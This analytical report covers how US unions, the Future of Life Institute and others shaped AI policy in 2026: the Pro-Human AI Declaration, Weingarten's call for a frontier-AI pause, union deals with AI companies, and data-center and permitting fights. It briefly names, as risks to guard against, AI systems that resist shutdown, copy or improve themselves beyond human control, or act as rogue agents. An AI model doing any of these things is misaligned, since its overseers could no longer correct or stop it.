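The Future of Life Institute invited church leaders, conservative academics, progressive organizers and union representatives to a meeting in New Orleans. They did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to The Verge Today's *Pro human ai declaration fli* (2026). The outcome, published in March 2026, was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles in five parts:

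- Keeping humans in charge: people must be able to override powerful AI systems and shut them down promptly, and no system may copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist a shutdown.
- Avoiding concentration of power: no AI monopolies, and a broad sharing of the benefits.
- Protecting the human experience: limits on products that make children emotionally dependent, and labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work.
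- Human agency and liberty, including strong privacy rights.
- Corporate accountability: legal liability for developers and deployers, independent safety standards, and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

One principle is nearly identical to the demand in the institute's October 2025 statement that no one develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The wording leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree and how much public support is enough, so the ban could last indefinitely.

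Three labor bodies endorsed the declaration: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA. Weingarten and SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, also signed as individuals. Endorsers could state reservations, and the Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that some of the liability provisions needed more work, but the labor bodies stated no reservations.

The AFL-CIO itself is not on the list, and its technology arm's endorsement does not bind the federation or its 65 affiliated unions. Three months later, the federation's executive council sent the convention its own AI resolution, which did not mention superintelligence. Most likely, the federation wanted a place in the coalition but was not ready to make the ban its policy.

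The institute brought the coalition to Washington on September 15, 2026, for an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" meant to push Congress to act faster. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists Senator Sanders, the right-wing strategist Bannon, Hollywood actors, clergy, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Weingarten sat on a panel. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler also appeared, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile far-left account.

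### How the AFT's president came to call for a pause

Weingarten's position changed quickly in 2026. The AFT reported that in a May speech she was "not calling for a total ban on AI or a Chromebook bonfire" and asked for a balance between benefits and harms.

The AFT set out its policy in a July 18 resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Its five headings are democracy, the environment, jobs, children and inequality. The AFT resolved to seek an enforceable right to negotiate over AI at every stage from purchase to oversight, and to defend workers who refuse unsafe or untested systems. It wants a "tech tax" on large technology companies, no student-facing AI in elementary schools, and a ban on companion chatbots for children up to at least age 16. The resolution does not mention rogue AI or extinction, and comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk where it opposes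 unrestricted AI in warfare.

Two months later, and five days after the Assembly, Weingarten published a column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). She wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents dominating or even extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction". VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* opened with that line. AI company insiders had also issued public warnings in September, and leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown.

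In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called on December 1 for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until enforceable, independently verified safeguards are in place. She also wants to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities in ways that could outrun human control. No other American union leader appears to have proposed restrictions this strong.

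Her pause is broader than the superintelligence clause she had endorsed in March, because it would stop work on some systems that companies are building now. Its effect would depend largely on who decides which systems pose a catastrophic risk, and it might stop very little if the developers decide.

Weingarten bases her call on union practice. The AFT already demands binding, independently certified commitments from AI companies that serve schools, and she would hold the whole industry to the same standard. She made the call three weeks after the union announced such an agreement with Anthropic (AFT, 2026). She considers the two consistent because she isn't asking anyone to walk away from companies that accept real safeguards.

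The same text describes another "existential threat", to the retirement savings of AFT members. On the day of the Assembly, the union had asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the debt behind the AI boom. The two worries conflict, because a pause could bring down the share prices that those pensions partly depend on. Mills Rodrigo (2026) argues more generally, in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, that workers' financial futures depend largely on AI's success, whatever their unions think of it.

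It is also unclear how far support for the pause is union policy. Weingarten called for it in the first person, while the July 18 resolution represents the AFT's position.

Other union presidents have kept to the subject of work and who profits from it. In April 2026 Weingarten and other labor leaders joined Sanders on Capitol Hill to warn that working people would suffer from unregulated AI, according to the AFT. That month Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quoted Shawn Fain of the autoworkers, who said that a handful of billionaires wanted all the profits and that the working class must get its "fair share". Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters has asked the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis. The Swedish outlet Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026) reported that Shuler, before the November midterms, called AI the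 biggest threat to jobs in a very long time. Lorena Gonzalez of the California federation comes closest to Weingarten. In 2025 she called unregulated AI an existential threat to humanity but did not ask for a halt.

### What each side gains

AI safety groups have money and expertise but few members. The Future of Life Institute could afford an $8 million advertising campaign in five states, Dawn reported, but critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss its work as "doomerism". The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) alone represents 1.8 million people, and a call for a pause from a teachers' union is much harder to dismiss as the concern of a few engineers.

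In May 2026 the AFL-CIO announced poll results showing that workers trust unions more than either political party to push for AI policies that protect workers (Ryan, 2026, *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*). The federation has an obvious interest in that result, and being trusted more than the two parties is a low standard. The result also concerns worker protection, and people who rely on a union to limit surveillance at work may have no view on whether it should help write tests for dangerous models.

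Unions gain technical arguments and access to conservatives. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll for the declaration, and the results show why that access is appealing. The poll surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026. Sixty-nine percent agreed that the development of superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, as well as strong public support, and 9 percent disagreed. Asked to choose between two general visions of AI, 80 percent preferred the one with humans in charge, including 89 percent of Harris voters and 73 percent of Trump voters. Ten percent preferred fast progress with few rules.

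The poll's margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give. That is wide for a sample of this size, but the gaps in the results are far wider. The wording is a bigger problem. The winning vision combined human control with child protection, privacy, limits on concentrated power and corporate accountability, so a parent who cared only about chatbots had good reason to choose it. The superintelligence question asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement, and it did not mention any cost of a ban. The poll is good evidence that voters of both parties dislike a lightly regulated AI industry, but weaker evidence that they would support a ban after its opponents had spent money against it. None of the findings the institute highlights concerns layoffs or collective bargaining, so unions cannot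 treat the poll as a mandate for their own program.

### A shared opponent without a shared program

These groups became allies because preemption threatened all the laws they supported at once, but their programs remain separate. Congress could adopt Weingarten's pause without limiting workplace surveillance. It could also adopt the AFT's July resolution without stopping any laboratory from training more capable systems.

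Civil-rights groups have their own agenda, centered on discrimination. Many, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, support the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024. The bill would forbid developers and deployers to use algorithms that discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and health care, and would require independent audits before and after deployment.

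A 2019 study in *Science*, which the Demand Progress letter cites, illustrates the harm. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them healthier than white patients who were equally sick. Nobody had lost control of the algorithm, and a test for dangerous capabilities would not have found the problem. A union contract might not have helped either, because the algorithm harmed patients. Job applicants and borrowers also have no union to bargain for them with the companies that reject them.

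The organizations that endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration include conservative groups such as the Institute for Family Studies, but not the Leadership Conference, UnidosUS or the National Action Network, which all signed letters with unions.

The harshest critics on the left object to the people and groups that unions now associate with. The World Socialist Web Site calls the Assembly a "red-brown alliance", meaning one between the left and fascists, and stresses that Weingarten shared a platform there with Bannon, whom it calls a fascist. It adds that no AFT educators voted on the union's September agreement with Microsoft.

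Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the coalition's achievement is getting such different people to endorse a clear alternative to the industry's path. His answer is fair as far as legislation goes, because endorsers accept the declaration's principles and none of Bannon's other views, and a bill on AI will need votes from both parties. It does not settle whether the association makes members who see Bannon as a threat to them trust their unions less. The complaint about democracy inside the union has some merit regarding the pause, which the July resolution does not mention.

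Critics on the right oppose the moratorium itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that it would let China overtake the United States, NPR reported. Weingarten replies that competition among nations cannot excuse a government from protecting its people. Her reply appeals to the government's duty but does not address Johnson's concern that Chinese developers would advance while American ones paused. Answering that concern would require a way to bring China into the pause.

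Unions also have trouble agreeing among themselves. Mills Rodrigo observes that the most visible opposition to AI has come from local protests against data centers, and that unions have mostly not led it. He attributes this largely to conflicting economic interests, since AI may eliminate some union members' jobs while other members earn their living building the data centers it runs in.

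## Agreements with AI companies and the division over data centers

Almost any union can support a law that stops employers from firing people by algorithm. A halt to data center construction is more divisive, because an electrician could lose a year's work. Data centers house the computers that train and run AI models, and the workers who build the centers are paid regardless of what the models later do. Office, media, transport and care workers have more reason to fear the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. "One loses, the other might gain," said Arthur Wheaton, a labor scholar at Cornell, in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

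### What the boom is worth to construction workers

Construction pays well by the hour, but each job ends when the building is finished. Data centers have kept many crews employed while other work declined. Private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, Mills Rodrigo reports. Spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. The two-year total passed $133 billion.

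Some of that money has changed local unions. In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has taken on hundreds of new apprentices, and its members work far more hours than before. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania, whose members had watched power plants close, recruited no apprentices for four years. When Fortune (2026) spoke to the local, it was assembling a class of more than 200 apprentices and needed more.

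A finished data center employs far fewer people than its construction does. Global Construction Review reports that The Barn, a $16 billion project in Saline Township, Michigan, that OpenAI and Oracle will use, is expected to create more than 2,500 construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on site, 1,500 elsewhere in the county and 1,000 indirect ones. That is about $36 million of investment for each permanent on-site job. The job figures are forecasts, and the companies behind a project have an interest in high ones.

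For electricians, every building is temporary work, and they need another project when one ends. This helps explain why their unions care so much about the pace of data center construction and oppose even a temporary halt. Opponents of data centers often point to the small permanent staff, which matters to a county weighing a tax break but matters little to electricians.

### The building trades' agreements

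AI companies and these workers need each other. OpenAI's plans depend on "legions of skilled construction workers", according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). On March 11, 2026, the company announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada.

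OpenAI promised to support TradesFutures, a nonprofit that NABTU and industry partners founded to bring people into union apprenticeships. According to NABTU (2026), OpenAI and NABTU also agreed to work together on labor standards, safety, policy and "project entitlement", the process of getting permission to build. OpenAI therefore gets political help as well as trained workers. The announcement gives no figure for the company's contribution.

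The partnership led to a labor agreement for the Michigan project. NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026), issued on April 20, says that all 14 unions will build The Barn under the National Maintenance Agreement, a standing set of contracts between the trades and industrial contractors. Such contracts typically rule out strikes during the work, which is valuable to a company that wants to build quickly. Bruce Beal of Related Companies, whose affiliate is leading the development, called Michigan's union workforce "a huge factor" in choosing the site.

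Neither announcement mentions what employers may do with the AI that the data centers will run. NABTU had leverage over OpenAI that few other unions have, and used it to get construction work. That is what its members pay it to do, but it doesn't help a clerk whose job the AI could take over.

Microsoft made its own agreement with NABTU the same month. It offers free AI courses and industry-recognized credentials to millions of construction workers, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026).

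The relationship became openly political in September 2026, when unions including the electricians and plumbers joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Bomey describes the alliance as a partnership to fight moratoriums on data center construction. Funds affiliated with Blackstone are among the equity investors in the Michigan project, according to Oracle's June 2026 press release. Legislators may listen to a local electrician even if they would dismiss a lobbyist for Blackstone.

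| Agreement | What the unions get | What the companies get |
|---|---|---|
| NABTU and OpenAI, March 2026 | Support for apprenticeships and a say in labor standards | Trained workers and help with policy and permits |
| The Barn, April 2026 | Union terms for more than 2,500 construction jobs | A large skilled workforce on agreed terms |
| NABTU and Microsoft, April 2026 | Free AI courses and credentials | Workers trained for AI projects |
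| American Infrastructure Alliance, September 2026 | Business allies against moratoriums | Labor allies against moratoriums |

The building trades have also sought legally binding rules. In January 2026 NABTU backed Senator Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act because it would set labor standards for data center construction. NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, said in the union federation's statement on the bill that any developer seeking to build safe, high-quality projects should adopt those standards.

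### The teachers' academy and the Microsoft partnership

The AFT, a teachers' union, has also made agreements with AI companies. In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million from three companies. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million, partly in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators over five years, or less than $60 per educator. Weingarten cited the carpenters' union, which runs training centers with industry partners, as a model.

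The comparison is weak in one respect, because carpenters who learn to use a new tool rarely advise the public on whether to buy it, whereas teachers help decide which products children use. Members who objected to the academy complained that companies hoping to sell AI to schools were paying for teachers' AI training. The funding doesn't prove that the training is biased. A fair test would be whether it teaches educators when to refuse a product, including a sponsor's.

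The AFT toughened its position in May 2026, when Weingarten began to emphasize AI's harms more. Its later agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic cover the companies' own conduct, which gives the union commitments to enforce.

In December 2023 the AFL-CIO formed a partnership with Microsoft, in which they agreed to share information about AI trends, bring workers' views into the development of the technology, and work together on public policy. Microsoft also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when workers tried to organize. Neutrality has since produced the clearest results, though largely through a separate 2022 agreement between Microsoft and the Communications Workers of America. In 2025 that union's members at ZeniMax, a Microsoft video game company, ratified a first contract that included protections on AI. The AFL-CIO now relies mainly on state legislation to limit how employers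 use AI.

### The dispute over a moratorium

Residents in many states have campaigned against data centers over electricity bills, water and noise. About seven in ten Americans oppose one in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Mills Rodrigo cites, and opponents won ballot initiatives in the November midterms. Building trades unions have been prominent opponents of state and national moratoriums on data centers.

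In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to the construction of new AI data centers until Congress enacted safeguards on AI safety, workers' share of the gains from AI, and the effects of data centers on power prices and the environment. The halt would give Congress a reason to act, because powerful companies would want it lifted. But construction workers would lose work until Congress acted, and they might wait a long time, since Congress has yet to pass a general law on AI at work.

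Don Slaiman, political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, argued in *The New York Times* in August that the public should support data centers if it wants to keep streaming films, banking online, hailing an Uber and talking to chatbots. He has a point about people who use these services daily and object to the buildings that run them. But online banking worked before the AI boom, so his argument shows that the country needs data centers without settling whether it needs to build them at the present speed.

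Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, answered him in *The Guardian* in September, arguing that labor must unite against data center construction because of the technology it makes possible. Office workers have little to gain from the building work and much to lose if AI takes over their tasks. But a halt would protect them less directly than Turner's argument suggests, because employers could still cut staff by using existing models running in existing data centers. Electricians would lose work immediately, while the benefit to clerks would be slower and less certain.

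Solidarity would be easier if someone compensated the electricians for lost work. Public spending on power lines, schools or housing could employ many of them. Without such a commitment, Turner is asking one group of union members to give up wages for another group's security.

The AFL-CIO has members on both sides of the data center dispute. Mills Rodrigo cites the federation's Resolution 7 as an example of union leaders' reluctance to side with the public against data centers, and attributes that reluctance to internal disunity. The resolution demands bargaining rights and a share of the gains. These demands suit the federation better than opposing data centers, because electricians and office workers can both support them.

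Weingarten also said over the summer that the AFT did not support a national halt to data center construction, although she appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled his legislation. That position is compatible with her December call for a pause on the most dangerous AI systems, since developers could stop work on those systems while most data centers kept operating and construction continued. However, companies would accumulate computing power during the pause and could move faster once it ended.

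Safety advocates have their own reason to care about data centers, which is that governments can find them far more easily than they can find a computer program. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, usually at a few very large sites, and a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful systems, therefore has a stronger reason than most to want construction to slow. Other safety proposals would not restrict construction. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, for example, would prohibit one kind of AI system, wherever its developers trained it.

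A construction moratorium is a crude safety measure. It would stop a data center meant for hospital records along with one meant for frontier training. Developers could keep improving their models on the chips they already have, or build abroad. A limit on large training runs would address the danger more precisely and put fewer electricians out of work, but it would need inspectors and reliable measurements of computing use. A moratorium would be easier to enforce because officials could refuse permits.

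### How unions divided over the 2026 permitting law

Congress took the opposite course from a moratorium. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced in September 2026, speeds up construction of energy projects and other infrastructure. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 House Democrats in favor. Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

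Data centers are a small part of the text, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure. Four changes matter most to data centers:

- **Permits:** Federal agencies have less time for environmental reviews and have to consider less in them.
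- **Lawsuits:** Opponents have less time to challenge an approval in court.
- **Electricity costs:** Large data centers have to pay for their power and for the grid upgrades they need.
- **Local governments:** A federal program offers them technical advice on data center projects.

The cost rules respond to a complaint many voters share. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under existing policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The result depends on federal regulators, who have to impose the charges.

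McIntosh (2026), in *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*, lists NABTU, eight individual unions and the national AFL-CIO among the permitting bill's supporters. The electricians' union is on the list, but it may have been the holdout that Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026) described on October 7 as a union that tends to align with utilities.

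The building trades presented BAAJA as a jobs bill. Brent Booker, president of the Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), said that his members had lost tens of thousands of job opportunities to delayed and canceled projects. The union judged the bill mainly by whether it would produce good union jobs with prevailing wages and apprenticeships (LIUNA, 2026). The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers welcomed the prospect of more power plants and told members in *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) that "once a project is approved, it stays approved". Neither LIUNA's statement nor the Boilermakers' press release after the vote, *Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), mentions AI.

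The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) opposed the bill. In its letter, the union accepts the need for efficient permits but objects to data centers on public land and to shorter environmental reviews. It adds that if an agency broke the rules on environmental review or historic preservation, courts could no longer halt a project on that ground alone while the agency corrected the mistake. Senators had offered an amendment to keep data centers out of national forests and off Interior Department land, and the union complained that the bill had no such safeguard (ILWU, 2026). The letter does not mention automation, which dockworkers have fought for decades.

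The Association of Flight Attendants addressed AI more directly. In a letter reproduced in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), its president, Sara Nelson, wrote that voters had shown their distrust of AI companies and wanted a say over data centers. She asked for federal minimum standards on jobs and the environment, with open local negotiations over each project. Her union opposed the bill, although the AFL-CIO, to which it belongs, backed it. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, was also opposed.

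A union's position on permits is a poor guide to its views on AI, and the split was not simply between unions that fear AI and unions that profit from it. The Teamsters supported BAAJA while campaigning against driverless trucks, since a union can want more construction and still want people to drive the trucks. The longshore workers objected mainly to protect rivers, public land and local communities.

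Nelson had urged the House to wait and let the next Congress write a stronger bill. Even with a Democratic House, changing the law would require the Senate's agreement and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
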